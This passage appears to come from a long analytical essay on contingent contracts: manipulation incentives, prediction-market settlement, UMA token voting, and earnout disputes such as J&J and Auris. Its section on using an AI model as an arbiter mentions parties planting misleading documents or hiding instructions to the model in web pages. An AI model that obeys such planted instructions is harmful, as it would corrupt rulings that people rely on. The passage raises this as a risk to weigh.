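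A firm can therefore instruct its agent to bargain as if the firm were patient, even when it isn't. Liang and Xu found that choosing the agent's level of patience well raised the firm's payoff, though the best level depended on the model and on whether the firm was buying or selling. Their agents could assume that the other side was as patient as it said. Outside an experiment, the other side would have to decide whether to believe such a claim, since anyone can make it.

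## Who decides what happened, and who can influence it

A contingent contract needs an event whose outcome the parties can verify later without taking each other's word for it. It would make no sense to base a payment on whether someone is patient, because anyone can claim to be. For the firm's seller and buyer, the event was the regulator's decision, which would be public and final. Many of the things people disagree about are harder to verify.

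### Four conditions

A contingency is workable if it meets four conditions. Each is easy to break:

- Both sides can observe it. Suppose an inventor licenses a process for a fee each time a manufacturer uses it. If she can't see inside the factory, she won't know what she is owed.
- A third party can verify it. Suppose a homeowner promises a decorator a bonus if the room looks cheerful. Both may know that it doesn't, but a judge would have no way to tell.
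- Neither side can cheaply change it. Alice could have won the whole cake by shining a red lamp on it.
- The loser will pay. The insurer that collected $10 million in premiums could not have paid $80 million after a drought that struck every farm.

Fixing one problem can cause another. If the decorator's bonus depended on the finishing date, a judge could check the date, but the decorator would have a reason to rush.

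### When a stake is worth manipulating

Let *S* be the difference that an outcome makes to a party's wealth. Suppose some action costs *c* and raises the chance of the outcome the party prefers by Δ*p*. A party that doesn't mind risk will take the action whenever

*c* < *S* × Δ*p*

The cost includes any penalty the party expects for getting caught.

Contract B, in which the buyer pays nothing now and $110 million on approval, fails this test badly, because the buyer controls the application once he owns the firm. Approval would make the firm worth $80 million more to him but would cost him $110 million, so he is $30 million better off without it. He could withdraw the application, and the seller, who expected to receive $88 million on average, would get nothing.

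The $80 million payment in contract A is the largest that avoids this. The buyer then gains $5 million either way, so he has no reason to sabotage the application, but no reason to work on it either. If another clinical trial would cost him $3 million and raise the chance of approval by 30 percentage points, he will run it only if approval leaves him at least $10 million better off than rejection. The payment on approval therefore can't exceed $70 million. Leaving aside the cost of the trial, it must also be more than $60 million, or no upfront price will suit both sides, given their forecasts. Sellers who accept an earnout, a part of the price that depends on the company's later results, face the same danger, and some end up in court over it.

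*A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2007) works out how large a bet can be when one party controls the outcome. In one example, a supplier promises to have stock ready for a fashion retailer, and the retailer promises to pay a penalty if it orders less than an agreed amount. In effect, they are betting on demand. Only the retailer learns whether demand is strong, so the contract has to depend on the size of its order, which both can see.

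Suppose the retailer's profits before any penalty, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large order | 10 | 3 |
| Small order | 6 | 5 |

The retailer puts the chance of strong demand at 70% and the supplier puts it at 40%, so each dollar of penalty for a small order adds 30 cents to their combined expected gain. If neither minded risk, they would want a very large penalty. But the largest that works is $2 million, the profit the retailer would lose by placing a large order in a weak season. If the penalty were $3 million, the retailer would order too much to avoid it, and the supplier would never collect. A $2 million penalty gives a speculative gain of $0.6 million. If the supplier were the more optimistic of the two, the retailer would instead pay when it placed a large order, and the limit would be $4 million, the cost of ordering too little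 in a strong season.

Eliaz and Spiegler also ask whether the parties can find the best bet when neither knows the other's forecast. They prove that a suitable procedure always exists if manipulation costs the retailer the same in both kinds of season, and never exists if it is free in one of them. If both costs are $3 million, the parties could hold a sealed-bid auction for the right to receive $3 million from the other if the order is large, and split the winning bid equally. Either party might end up buying or selling this right, so neither has a one-sided reason to exaggerate. *Bargaining Over Bets* extends the analysis to outcomes that depend on what both parties do.

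### Paying employees to predict

A prediction market sells tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, and people read the ticket price as a forecast. Some companies run these markets for their staff, who may know whether a new factory will open on time. The staff may also be able to speed up or delay the opening.

In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) model traders who can spend effort to change a project's odds of success. Optimists buy tickets and help the project, while pessimists bet against it and hinder it. Much of this effort is wasted because it cancels out.

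Efforts to help and to harm the project don't cancel completely. Suppose two equally risk-averse employees put the chance of success at 50% and 10%. In the model, the ticket price is 25 cents and their stakes are the same size. An effort that raises the odds by a tenth takes the optimist's estimate from 50% to 52.4%, while an equal effort against the project takes the pessimist's from 10% to only 9.2%. The optimist has more to gain from trying, so the project's chances improve overall. If the price were above 50 cents, the pessimist would have more to gain and the market would hurt the project. Either way, the company learns something from the price, but the market also changes the project's chance of success.

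A company could pay for accurate forecasts without running a market. Under a *proper scoring rule*, people expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. One such rule pays $1 minus the square of the forecast's error. An employee who gives a product launch a 20% chance of success gets 36 cents if it succeeds and 96 cents if it fails, so she would earn 60 cents more by sabotaging a launch that would otherwise succeed.

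In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) look for payments that never reward people for harming the organisation that asks for the forecast. In this example, the company could add a flat $1 for a successful launch. The bonus doesn't depend on her forecast, so honesty still pays best, and she now gets $1.36 after a success and 96 cents after a failure. This is expensive because everyone who could sabotage the launch needs a bonus. Shi and colleagues prove that with *n* forecasters, removing the bad incentives can multiply the company's payments by a factor proportional to *n*.

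Forecasters can influence events without interfering with the project directly, because people act on forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for using their predictions to influence events, and constructs a simple class of rules that don't. A related problem arises when a manager asks an expert which of two projects to fund, then scores her forecast for the funded project. Under the rule above, an honest expert expects 91 cents for a project with a 10% chance of success and 75 cents for one with a 50% chance. She would earn more on average if the manager chose the worse project, because its result is easier to predict.

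In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson finds that making experts compete removes their incentive to steer a manager's choice of project. If two equally well-informed experts each receive their own score minus the other's, both expect zero whichever project the manager picks.

### Pushing the price of Bitcoin

The best evidence of large-scale manipulation comes from Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market. In February 2026 it launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. The contract took its price from an automated feed that averages several exchanges, so nobody had to argue about the result. But a trader who had bet on the contract could change the result by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the window closed.

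Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that traders did trade to influence the outcome of bets. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The jump was almost four times as large in windows that were nearly even, where a small push was most likely to decide the bet. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which wouldn't normally happen if the trades reflected real news.

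The researchers examined the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading. When the late trading ran against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They attribute $8.2 million in profits over two months to 821 accounts, mostly at the expense of ordinary traders. But they identified these accounts by their profits, so some of the owners may have been lucky.

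A rule change provides a better test. From 14 August, Polymarket settled contracts on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. The push cost as much as before but had far less effect on the chance of winning. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and the remaining late pushes didn't help their side win. A longer contract also seems to help, because the price has more time to move away from the level where a push could matter. Late trading on Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had risen by only about 7%.

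### Choosing what to measure

Parties can also prevent manipulation by tying payments to something that neither controls. Suppose a homeowner wants a mortgage with lower repayments if house prices fall. If the repayments depended on the sale price of her own house, she would have less reason to maintain it. Tying them to an index of local prices avoids this problem, but the index could rise while prices on her street fall. The lender may know much more than she does about how often that happens.

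*The Insurance is the Lemon* (Hartman-Glaser and Hébert, 2019) shows how this can stop people from sharing risk at all. In its example, good and bad times are equally likely. A dollar is worth 50 cents to the borrower in good times and $1.50 in bad times. The lender minds bad times less and values a dollar at 75 cents in good times and $1.25 in bad times. An index is supposed to show whether times are good or bad, but only the lender knows whether it works. The table scales the example up to a loan of $300 and ignores interest.

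| Repayment | Cost to the borrower | Value to the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 in all cases | $300 | $300 |
| $800 if an accurate index shows good times, otherwise nothing | $200 | $300 |
| $800 if a useless index shows good times, otherwise nothing | $400 | $400 |

If the index is accurate, the borrower saves the equivalent of $100 and the lender breaks even, but if it is useless, the lender makes $100 at her expense. A lender is therefore keener to offer the indexed loan when the index is useless. If all the other lenders offer ordinary loans, the borrower can reasonably treat the indexed offer as a bad sign and refuse it, even when the index is accurate.

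Competition among lenders can solve the problem. If every lender offers an indexed loan when the index is good and an ordinary loan when it isn't, the borrower can trust their offers as a sign of the index's quality, since no lender could fool her alone. But a market in which nobody offers indexed loans is also stable, and the model doesn't guarantee that lenders in such a market will start offering them.

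The borrower's worry here is that the lender knows more about how accurate the index is, whereas Geanakoplos and Sebenius's bettors had to worry that the other side knew more about the event itself. Hartman-Glaser and Hébert find that this breakdown doesn't occur if everyone knows the index is accurate, even if the lender knows more about where house prices are heading. Their model is one possible explanation for why mortgages that share changes in house prices are rare in the United States, although they are legal. A possible remedy is to have someone other than the lender check how closely the index has followed the prices of houses like the borrower's.

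### How a token vote settles a dispute

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. It can hold both sides' money from the start and pay the winner automatically, so the loser can't refuse to pay. But the program can't detect events outside the blockchain by itself, so it needs an *oracle*, the person, institution or mechanism that declares which outcome occurred and therefore determines who gets the money.

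A price feed was enough for the Bitcoin contract, but it can't determine whether two countries have made peace. For such questions, Polymarket uses UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on disputed answers. Polymarket's *Resolution* and UMA's *FAQs* describe the process:

1. Anyone can propose an answer by putting up a bond, typically $750.
2. Other people have two hours to challenge it. If nobody does, the answer stands and each winning ticket pays $1.
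3. A challenger puts up an equal bond, and a new round begins with a second proposal. A challenge to that proposal sends the question to a vote.
4. People present evidence and argue in UMA's online chat rooms for a day or two.
5. Token holders who have staked their tokens, which means locking them up, submit secret votes within 24 hours. They reveal them over the next 24. Votes count in proportion to the tokens staked.
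6. An answer wins if at least 65% of all staked tokens back it. Otherwise the question goes to another round of voting.
7. The winner of the dispute gets their own bond back and half of the loser's. Token holders who voted for a losing answer, or didn't vote, lose 0.1% of their stake to those who voted for the winning one.

A disputed question usually takes four to six days. In rare cases where neither answer applies, each ticket pays 50 cents.

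UMA argues that corrupting a vote would cost far more than it could earn. An attacker would need 65% of the tokens, and the tokens would lose most of their value once people saw that the oracle couldn't be trusted. Because staked tokens stay locked for a week, the attacker couldn't sell them before the price fell.

This argument is strong when the truth is obvious, but much weaker when the wording is ambiguous, because nobody can prove that a vote was dishonest and the token may not lose value at all. The 0.1% penalty is also small. A voter with $1 million in staked tokens risks $1,000 by voting for the wrong answer. If the same person stands to gain $50,000 from that answer and their vote raises its chance of winning by five percentage points, they expect to gain $2,500. The penalty also applies to anyone who votes for the losing answer, even honestly, so someone who thinks the largest holders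 are about to vote for a false answer will save money by joining them.

In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran was stuck in a dispute over whether an interim agreement met the contract's terms. According to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026), the two countries had announced an agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The decision passed to UMA's voters, nine of whom controlled half the voting power. Under the 65% rule, those nine could together block any answer but would need some support from others to impose one.

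In another case, traders disputed the outcome of an $85 million market about whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin in May. The Defiant's report on that dispute cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that in most disputed markets, more than half the votes came from the ten largest accounts. The newspaper linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. These figures don't measure how often a voter's own bet changed the result.

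UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that people are generally suspicious of anyone with a large position in an ambiguous market. That suspicion may make the holder's arguments less persuasive, but it doesn't reduce the weight of their votes. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

Better drafting would prevent some disputes. Polymarket tells traders to look beyond a market's title to its full terms, which name a source for the answer and specify how to handle unusual cases. Polymarket can clarify the terms after trading has begun, but every clarification will then help one side and hurt the other. It can't change the basic intent of the question.

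### An AI model as arbiter

Ava and Ben, who traded on whether a moral theory was true, had no official source they could name to settle the trade. Forethought suggests that people like them could agree to let an AI model decide. They would choose a developer they both roughly trust, the exact question and the date on which to ask it. The model might not exist when they sign. They would also agree on tests of fairness, openness and rigour that the model must pass before it could rule for either of them or cancel the deal.

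The case for using a model as the arbiter is that it has no personal relationship with the parties. Its biases may be easier to audit than a human's, and it could build a reputation by answering many similar questions fairly. Some of UMA's voters held tickets in the markets they judged, which a model wouldn't need to do.

If the model already exists, the parties can test it before they sign. Traders in the Iran market could have asked it in advance whether an interim agreement to reopen a strait would count as permanent peace. If they didn't like the answer, they could have rewritten the question while nobody yet knew which side the change would favour.

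But practice can also give one side an advantage. Someone who has tried a thousand versions of a question may know which wording changes the answer in a close case, and could propose it as neutral. The other side would be like a borrower offered an unfamiliar index. Choosing a model that doesn't exist yet prevents this, but then neither party knows how it will reason, and its developer could come to have a stake in the answer. Forethought acknowledges that the parties would have to negotiate the choice of model and prompt, but thinks people should be able to agree on terms before anyone knows the answer to the underlying question.

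A model can also make the same mistake many times. If 10,000 contracts, each with $5,000 at stake, depend on one ruling, the people on the losing side together stand to gain $50 million from changing it. They might plant misleading documents where the model will look for evidence, or hide instructions to the model in a web page. Requiring several developers' models to agree would make such manipulation more expensive, although models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

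A model's rulings on moral questions are also harder to check. People can often compare its rulings on football results or ceasefires with other evidence and learn how reliable it is, but no later event will show whether it was right about a moral theory. Ava and Ben would have to infer its reliability from its record on other kinds of question, or from the quality of its arguments, which they might judge differently.

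Even a perfect ruling wouldn't make the loser pay. A smart contract could hold money that Ava and Ben already have and release it after the model's ruling, but it can't hold the future resources they want to trade.

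## Earnouts in company acquisitions

For decades, people have sold companies partly for an earnout, a payment that depends on the company's later results. SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents sellers after a sale closes, has worked on deals with more than $90 billion in potential earnout payments, according to its *2024 M&A Claims Insights Report*. Earnouts therefore provide a long record of what happens after a buyer and seller who disagree about a company's prospects agree to let its later results determine part of the price.

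### How an earnout works

When the drug company Sanofi bought its rival Genzyme in 2011, the two sides disagreed about whether Genzyme had fixed the problems at its factories and how much its new drug Lemtrada would earn. *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Quinn 2013) describes the compromise. Sanofi paid $74 a share in cash and promised up to $14 more. It would owe $1 if Genzyme met production targets, $1 if US regulators approved Lemtrada, and $12 in four steps as sales passed thresholds between $400 million and $2.8 billion.

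When a payment depends on a threshold, a small difference in sales can cost the buyer a lot. If sales had been just short of $1.8 billion, one more order could have cost Sanofi $3 for every Genzyme share it had bought. A sliding scale, in which the buyer pays a few cents for each extra dollar of sales, avoids these jumps.

The choice of target also determines who can manipulate it. Goulston & Storrs' *What's Market Earnout Provisions* reports that in studies by the American Bar Association, roughly 50% to 70% of earnouts depend mainly on revenue or on EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Suppose a buyer will owe $5 million if EBITDA reaches $10 million, and the business is on course for $10.2 million. The buyer could avoid the whole payment by charging the business an extra $300,000 for head-office services. That charge wouldn't reduce revenue, but managers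 who will share in the earnout could reach a revenue target by selling at a loss.

The median earnout lasts 24 months, and SRS Acquiom's *2025 Deal Terms Study* (2025) finds that periods are getting shorter. The buyer usually runs the business during that time, but sellers get little protection, according to Goulston & Storrs' summary. Buyers seldom promise to run the business as before, and even more rarely promise to maximize the earnout. Fewer than a third of earnouts *accelerate*, meaning that the buyer must pay early, if the business changes hands. More than half let the buyer deduct from the earnout money that the sellers owe it under other parts of the contract.

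As a compromise, buyers often promise "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach a target. According to SRS Acquiom's *M&A Undisclosed Liability Claims and Earnout Achievement* (2025), 49% to 76% of life-sciences deals included such a promise in each year from 2022 to 2024, compared with 10% to 29% of other deals.

### Why buyers and sellers use them

Sanofi and Genzyme used their earnout to complete a sale despite different forecasts, much as the firm's seller and buyer used contract A. An earnout can also reveal what a seller knows. Suppose a buyer offers a choice between $10 million in cash and $6 million plus $8 million more if the business reaches a target. A seller who knows that the chance of reaching the target is 80% values the second offer at $12.4 million and takes it, while one who knows that the chance is 20% values it at $7.6 million and takes the cash.

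Buyers may have private information too. For example, a buyer that plans to shelve a product can safely offer a huge payment for its success. So a seller should ask why the buyer wants to pay this way, just as Ben had to ask why Ana wanted his ticket.

Earnouts can give managers who sell their company a reason to stay and work hard. Barbopoulos, Molyneux and Wilson studied earnouts in purchases of financial institutions and found that buyers gained more, in both the short and the long run, when they kept the target's managers. Buyers are probably keener to keep good managers, though, so keeping them may not have caused all of the gain. Using an earnout to motivate managers also conflicts with using it to settle a difference in forecasts, because managers need to be able to influence the outcome for it to motivate them, but a bet on that outcome is fair only if neither side can influence it.

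An earnout also postpones part of the price, which can suit both sides if the buyer is short of cash and the seller is patient. But they could get the same gain from an ordinary instalment, without making the payment conditional.

### What the studies can tell apart

Kohers and Ang (2000) found larger gains for buyers, and higher premiums for sellers, in deals with earnouts than in deals where the buyer paid everything at closing. These results are consistent with earnouts creating joint gains, but they could also reflect other differences between companies that sell with an earnout and those that don't. The premium will also look too high if researchers count the whole earnout as though the buyer were certain to pay it.

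Cain, Denis and Denis (2011) found in *Earnouts* that the size, length and targets of these contracts varied widely. On average, the earnout made up about a third of the total price. It tended to be larger in industries with high growth or volatile returns, and the researchers concluded that companies design earnouts to reduce the costs of uncertainty about value. But sellers in those industries may also know much more than buyers, so the pattern alone isn't enough to distinguish honest disagreement from private information.

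Quinn tried to test whether sellers use earnouts to show that they have good private information. Accounting rules require buyers to report how much they expect to pay, and Quinn reasoned that if sellers did use earnouts this way, buyers would discover the good news after closing and raise their estimates. The average estimate instead fell from 70% of the maximum to just under 55% over eight quarters, though the difference between the estimates at closing and those afterwards was not statistically significant. Quinn concluded that earnouts mainly deal with uncertainty that both sides share.

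The test is limited because steady estimates are compatible with both explanations. A buyer who understood the seller's signal would have raised its estimate as soon as the seller accepted the earnout, and would have no reason to expect more good news later. If the fall is real, buyers may have been too optimistic at first, or the businesses may have done worse under their new owners. Buyers also have an accounting reason to start with a high estimate, because lowering it later adds to their reported profits.

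### How common they are and how much they pay

Earnouts have become more common. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) compares private-company sales in 2025 with earlier sales. Every row except the one for biotechnology and pharmaceuticals leaves out life-sciences companies or covers other groups of buyers.

| Type of deal | Share with an earnout, 2014–2022 | Share with an earnout, 2025 |
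| --- | --- | --- |
| All deals outside life sciences | 17% | 24% |
| Biotechnology and pharmaceuticals | 72% | 78% |
| Deals of $50 million or less | 23% | 30% |
| Deals above $750 million | 5% | 6% |
| US private-equity buyers | 13% | 24% |

The rise hasn't been steady. Outside life sciences, the share of deals with earnouts jumped to 33% in 2023 and fell to 22% in 2024. These figures cover only deals that SRS Acquiom worked on, including the more than 2,300 in *2026 M&A Deal Terms Study* (Wallen, 2026). A separate survey, Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026), found earnouts in 19% of deals, up from 13% a year earlier. Two-thirds of those earnouts were between 10% and 50% of the purchase price.

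Earnouts are often a large part of the potential price of a small company. In 2025, the median earnout in deals of $50 million or less could add 57% to the payment at closing. That median has ranged from 38% to 68% since 2020.

Sellers usually receive much less than the maximum earnout. The 2024 claims report covers 100 deals outside life sciences in which an earnout had fallen due, with more than $3.6 billion in potential payments. Buyers paid something in 59% of the deals, but they paid only 21% of the potential total. Across all the deals, the average payout was 35% of the maximum and the median was 14%. The 21% is lower than the 35% because larger earnouts tended to pay a smaller fraction. Biotechnology and pharmaceutical buyers paid a similar share, 19% of the $38.4 billion that had fallen due in 128 deals by mid-2025.

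The sellers may have made good deals even though about four-fifths of the potential earnout went unpaid. When a buyer pays nothing, its lower forecast may have been right. The two sides may also have set the maximum at a level that neither expected to reach. Whether the sellers did well depends on how much cash at closing they gave up for each dollar of potential earnout, which the payout figures don't include. If they gave up 10 cents and received 21, they did well, but if they gave up 50, they did badly.

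Sellers who count the maximum earnout as part of the price will probably receive less than they expect. If a small company sells for $30 million at closing with the median 2025 earnout, its owners could earn up to another $17.1 million. At the average payout of 35% of the maximum, they would get about $6 million.

### Johnson & Johnson and Auris Health

Targets set by a regulator should be easier to verify than profits, but a buyer can still decide whether the company reaches them. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a start-up led by the surgical-robotics pioneer Frederic Moll. Auris had two robots, Monarch for finding and treating lung cancer and iPlatform for a wider range of surgery. J&J's own surgical robot, Verb, was behind schedule. J&J paid $3.4 billion at closing and promised up to $2.35 billion more for ten milestones:

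| Milestone | Payment | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iPlatform: clearance for a first pair of abdominal procedures | $400 million | End of 2021 |
| iPlatform: clearance for four wider groups of procedures | $150 million each | End of 2023 |
| Monarch: clearance for urinary-tract procedures | $100 million | End of 2020 |
| Monarch: clearance for destroying diseased soft tissue | $100 million | End of 2022 |
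| Either robot: clearance for a digestive-tract procedure | $150 million | End of 2023 |
| Robot sales of $575 million in total | $500 million | End of 2022 |
| Robot sales of $1.65 billion in total | $500 million | End of 2024 |

Auris was afraid that J&J would favour Verb. It accepted the earnout after J&J promised to pursue the regulatory milestones with the effort it usually gave a "priority medical device". J&J also agreed not to consider the cost of the earnout when making decisions. Effort is hard for a court to judge, but here a court could compare it with J&J's effort on Velys, an orthopaedic robot that was its one comparable priority product.

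The trial judge found in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024) that J&J broke the promise almost immediately. Within days of closing, it set up Project Manhattan, a contest between iPlatform and Verb. More than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to prepare a months-old prototype for seven procedures, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion on the appeal, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026). iPlatform won, but J&J then combined the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the team. Velys never went through anything similar.

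J&J forecast that combining the robots would delay the launch by a year, to 2024, after all the iPlatform deadlines had passed. When the chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the comparison improved once he considered what would happen to the contingent payment. In April 2020 J&J cut its estimate of the whole earnout to zero and recorded a gain of about $984 million. It gave up on iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

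Fixed deadlines gave J&J a strong incentive to delay. The six milestones at issue for iPlatform were worth $1.15 billion. Will blended the two sides' pre-merger estimates, which gave a 75% chance of reaching the first milestone and an 80% chance of reaching each of the others. J&J could therefore expect to pay 0.75 × $400 million + 0.8 × $750 million = $900 million if it kept its promise. It could avoid that entire payment through a delay that cost it one year of sales.

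Will also found that J&J had committed fraud over one of Monarch's milestones. In January 2019 Gorsky told Moll that the $100 million payment for this milestone was so certain that J&J regarded it as money up front. The milestone depended on a J&J catheter. A patient in a study of that catheter had died the month before, regulators were investigating, and J&J's deal team had learned of this ten days before the call. Auris didn't find out until after the sale closed. Sellers face this danger when a buyer has private information, and J&J's offer to pay on a contingency was a clue that Auris could have questioned.

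In September 2024 Will awarded the sellers just over $1 billion, which covered the $900 million, about $61 million for the fraud, and interest. J&J appealed, and the Supreme Court reversed one part of the decision because of the contract's wording. The milestones required 510(k) clearance, which is for devices that closely resemble one already on the market. After the sale, the regulator decided that new robots like iPlatform would need a different route to their first approval.

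Will had held that the duty of good faith implicit in every Delaware contract required J&J to pursue the new route. The Supreme Court disagreed. The regulator had warned Auris in October 2018 that the usual route might not be available, so the two sides could have foreseen the change and written a broader condition. The sellers therefore lost the $300 million awarded for the first milestone. They kept the award for the other five because, if iPlatform had received its first approval by the new route, it could have used the usual one for later procedures.

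That left about $661 million before interest. On 26 January 2026 the trial court entered an agreed final judgment of about $811 million. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers, calls it the largest earnout award in Delaware's history. The sellers had waited almost seven years, and the trial alone involved more than 6,200 exhibits and 78 days of depositions.

### Do earnouts turn into lawsuits?

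Ten years before J&J bought Auris, another Delaware judge warned in *Airborne Health, Inc. v. Squid Soap, LP* that an earnout "often converts today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation over the outcome" (Laster, 2009).

The case concerned Squid Soap, a soap dispenser that leaves an ink spot on a child's hand, which takes 20 seconds of washing to remove. In 2007 its owners sold the business to Airborne, a company known for a supplement marketed as a cold remedy. Airborne paid $1 million in cash and promised up to $26.5 million more if the business met its targets, so about 96% of the possible price was contingent. Laster inferred that the sellers were willing to bet heavily on their product.

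The sellers of Squid Soap had a right to get the business back if Airborne missed certain thresholds, but they didn't make Airborne promise to spend anything on marketing. Airborne soon faced lawsuits and government action for making false health claims, and agreed to pay $23.5 million to settle one lawsuit and another $30 million to settle with the Federal Trade Commission. The sellers alleged that the scandal ruined the product, which Airborne had relabelled "Squid Soap by Airborne". Airborne tried to return the business, but the sellers refused to take it back and sued.

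Laster ruled for Airborne on almost every issue, noting that the sellers could easily have written a spending commitment into the contract. The sellers' right to take the business back would have helped if Airborne had merely lost interest, but it was worth much less once the brand had been damaged by its association with Airborne.

Deal Points' *Post-Closing Earnouts in M&A Transactions* (2011) distinguishes disputes about whether a company met its target from disputes about why it didn't. The sellers of Squid Soap and Auris both sued over why the target was missed. A more precise target would not have settled either case, because the sellers were complaining about how the buyer had treated their business.

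The 2024 claims report offers a rough test of Laster's warning. Sellers objected to the earnout in writing in 28 of its 100 deals, and a court or arbitrator issued a final judgment in only three. Disputes are common, then, but few end in a final judgment as Auris's did. Buyers paid nothing in 41 of the deals, so even if all 28 objections came from those deals, the sellers in at least 13 received nothing and did not object in writing.

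The figure of three in a hundred probably understates how often earnouts lead to lawsuits. It leaves out lawsuits settled before judgment, and the sample excludes earnouts still in dispute. In the same report, other claims after a sale, such as a buyer's complaint about unpaid taxes, reach judgment in about 1% of all deals. Earnouts may therefore be more likely to end in a judgment, but three cases are too few to measure the difference reliably.

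Court opinions are even less representative because they concern disputes that the parties couldn't settle. The sellers of Auris had enough money at stake to justify years of litigation, but for the sellers of a small company who are owed $2 million, the legal costs might exceed the earnout. SRS Acquiom's deals may also be unusual because the sellers had hired a professional to look after their interests.

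Of the sellers in the report who contested an earnout, only 17% got a larger payment. Some may have had weak cases, but the low rate also gives buyers a reason to break their promises. The damages in the Auris case were based on what the sellers could have expected to receive. If sellers always sued and won, a buyer that broke its promise would therefore save nothing, even before interest and legal costs. If they won only half the time, a buyer in J&J's position could expect to save $450 million.

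## Whether negotiators find and keep contingent deals

Records of company sales cover only the earnouts that both sides signed. They don't show how often a sale fell through because nobody suggested an earnout or because one side refused it. In experiments, researchers can observe the pairs of negotiators who fail as well as those who succeed.

### What stops people from proposing a bet

In *It's a Bet!*, Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005) studied when negotiators with different expectations make a contingent agreement. They argued that negotiators are most likely to do so when they treat the negotiation as a problem to solve and look for ways to use their differences. They expected this approach to depend on how much negotiators care about their relationship with the other side and how accountable they are to someone else for the result, and predicted fewer contingent agreements when one of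 these concerns outweighs the other.

The researchers varied both concerns in two experiments. In the first, participants negotiated a deal with room for joint gains, and the researchers measured whether the two sides reached a contingent agreement and how much they gained together. In the second, participants responded to a scenario. Both experiments supported the prediction.

Suppose the homeowner who doubts that her room will be ready in two months has hired her cousin, and nobody else cares what she pays. To avoid an argument, she might accept his promise that it will be. A manager who hires a stranger and has to defend the price to her boss might spend the whole meeting pushing for a discount. Neither is likely to suggest making the price depend on when the work is finished. If finding such a deal requires balancing concern for the relationship with concern for the price, encouraging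 the manager to build a friendly relationship could help, but the same advice could make things worse for the homeowner.

These experiments help explain which negotiators find a contingent agreement, but they don't show how much having that option increases joint gains. Pairs who solve problems together may also do better on the rest of the deal, so a higher joint gain may not come from the contingent agreement.

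### Optimism and failure to agree

The usual argument for contingent contracts rests on the assumption that conflicting forecasts block deals. *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* provides evidence that they do. Its subjects first made ten choices between a safer gamble, which paid $4.00 or $3.20, and a riskier one, which paid $7.70 or $0.20. The chance of the higher amount rose from 10% to 100% over the ten choices, and more cautious people chose the safer gamble more often. The subjects then bargained for 15 rounds with the same anonymous partner over a number that one wanted high and the other wanted low. In two of the three versions, the result was uncertain if they failed to agree.

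Subjects who were too optimistic about that result were significantly more likely to fail to reach a deal, and they took more aggressive final positions. Risk aversion had no statistically significant effect on how often pairs failed to agree, although there was some evidence that it led people to ask for less and earn less.

A little optimism can cancel out risk aversion. In the paper's example, someone with square-root utility has equal chances of getting 100 or 200 if the talks fail, and would settle for 146. If they think the chance of getting 200 is 54%, they will hold out for 150, as a risk-neutral person with accurate beliefs would. Now suppose two people with square-root utility are dividing 300, and an impasse gives 200 to one of them and 100 to the other, with equal chances. They can settle if their beliefs are accurate. But if each thinks they have a 60% chance of getting the 200,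 each will hold out for about 156, and they can't settle because their demands add up to more than 300.

Some earlier writers on disputes recommended making the result of an impasse more uncertain, so that cautious people would settle to avoid the risk. The experiment supports making it less uncertain, because more uncertainty leaves more room for optimism.

The subjects brought their own beliefs to the experiment, so the optimists may also have differed in other ways, such as being more competitive. A contingent contract could not easily have helped the subjects either, because they disagreed about what would happen if they failed to reach a deal, and they could find out only by failing to reach one. The buyer and seller of the firm, by contrast, disagreed about a regulator's decision, which would arrive whether or not they made a deal.

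### Uncertainty and trades across issues

Uncertainty can hurt a negotiation even when both sides agree on the odds. *Playing it safe* (Schauer, Majer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 502 participants negotiated over several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other.

In a simple version of such a negotiation, each side gets 40 points for winning its important issue and 4 for giving way on the other, for a total of 44. If they meet in the middle on both issues, each gets 24 + 12 = 36. The best deal is therefore for each to give way on the issue it cares less about, as Israel and Egypt did over the Sinai.

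The researchers had two competing predictions about how uncertain payoffs would affect negotiations. One was that uncertainty would help. Suppose one issue is worth a guaranteed $14 to a negotiator and another is worth a guaranteed $7. If each payoff instead has a 70% chance of arriving, the amounts must rise to $20 and $10 to keep the same average. The gap between them grows from $7 to $10, which might make it easier to see which issue matters more. The other prediction was that negotiators would focus on the risk and settle for compromises that reduced it.

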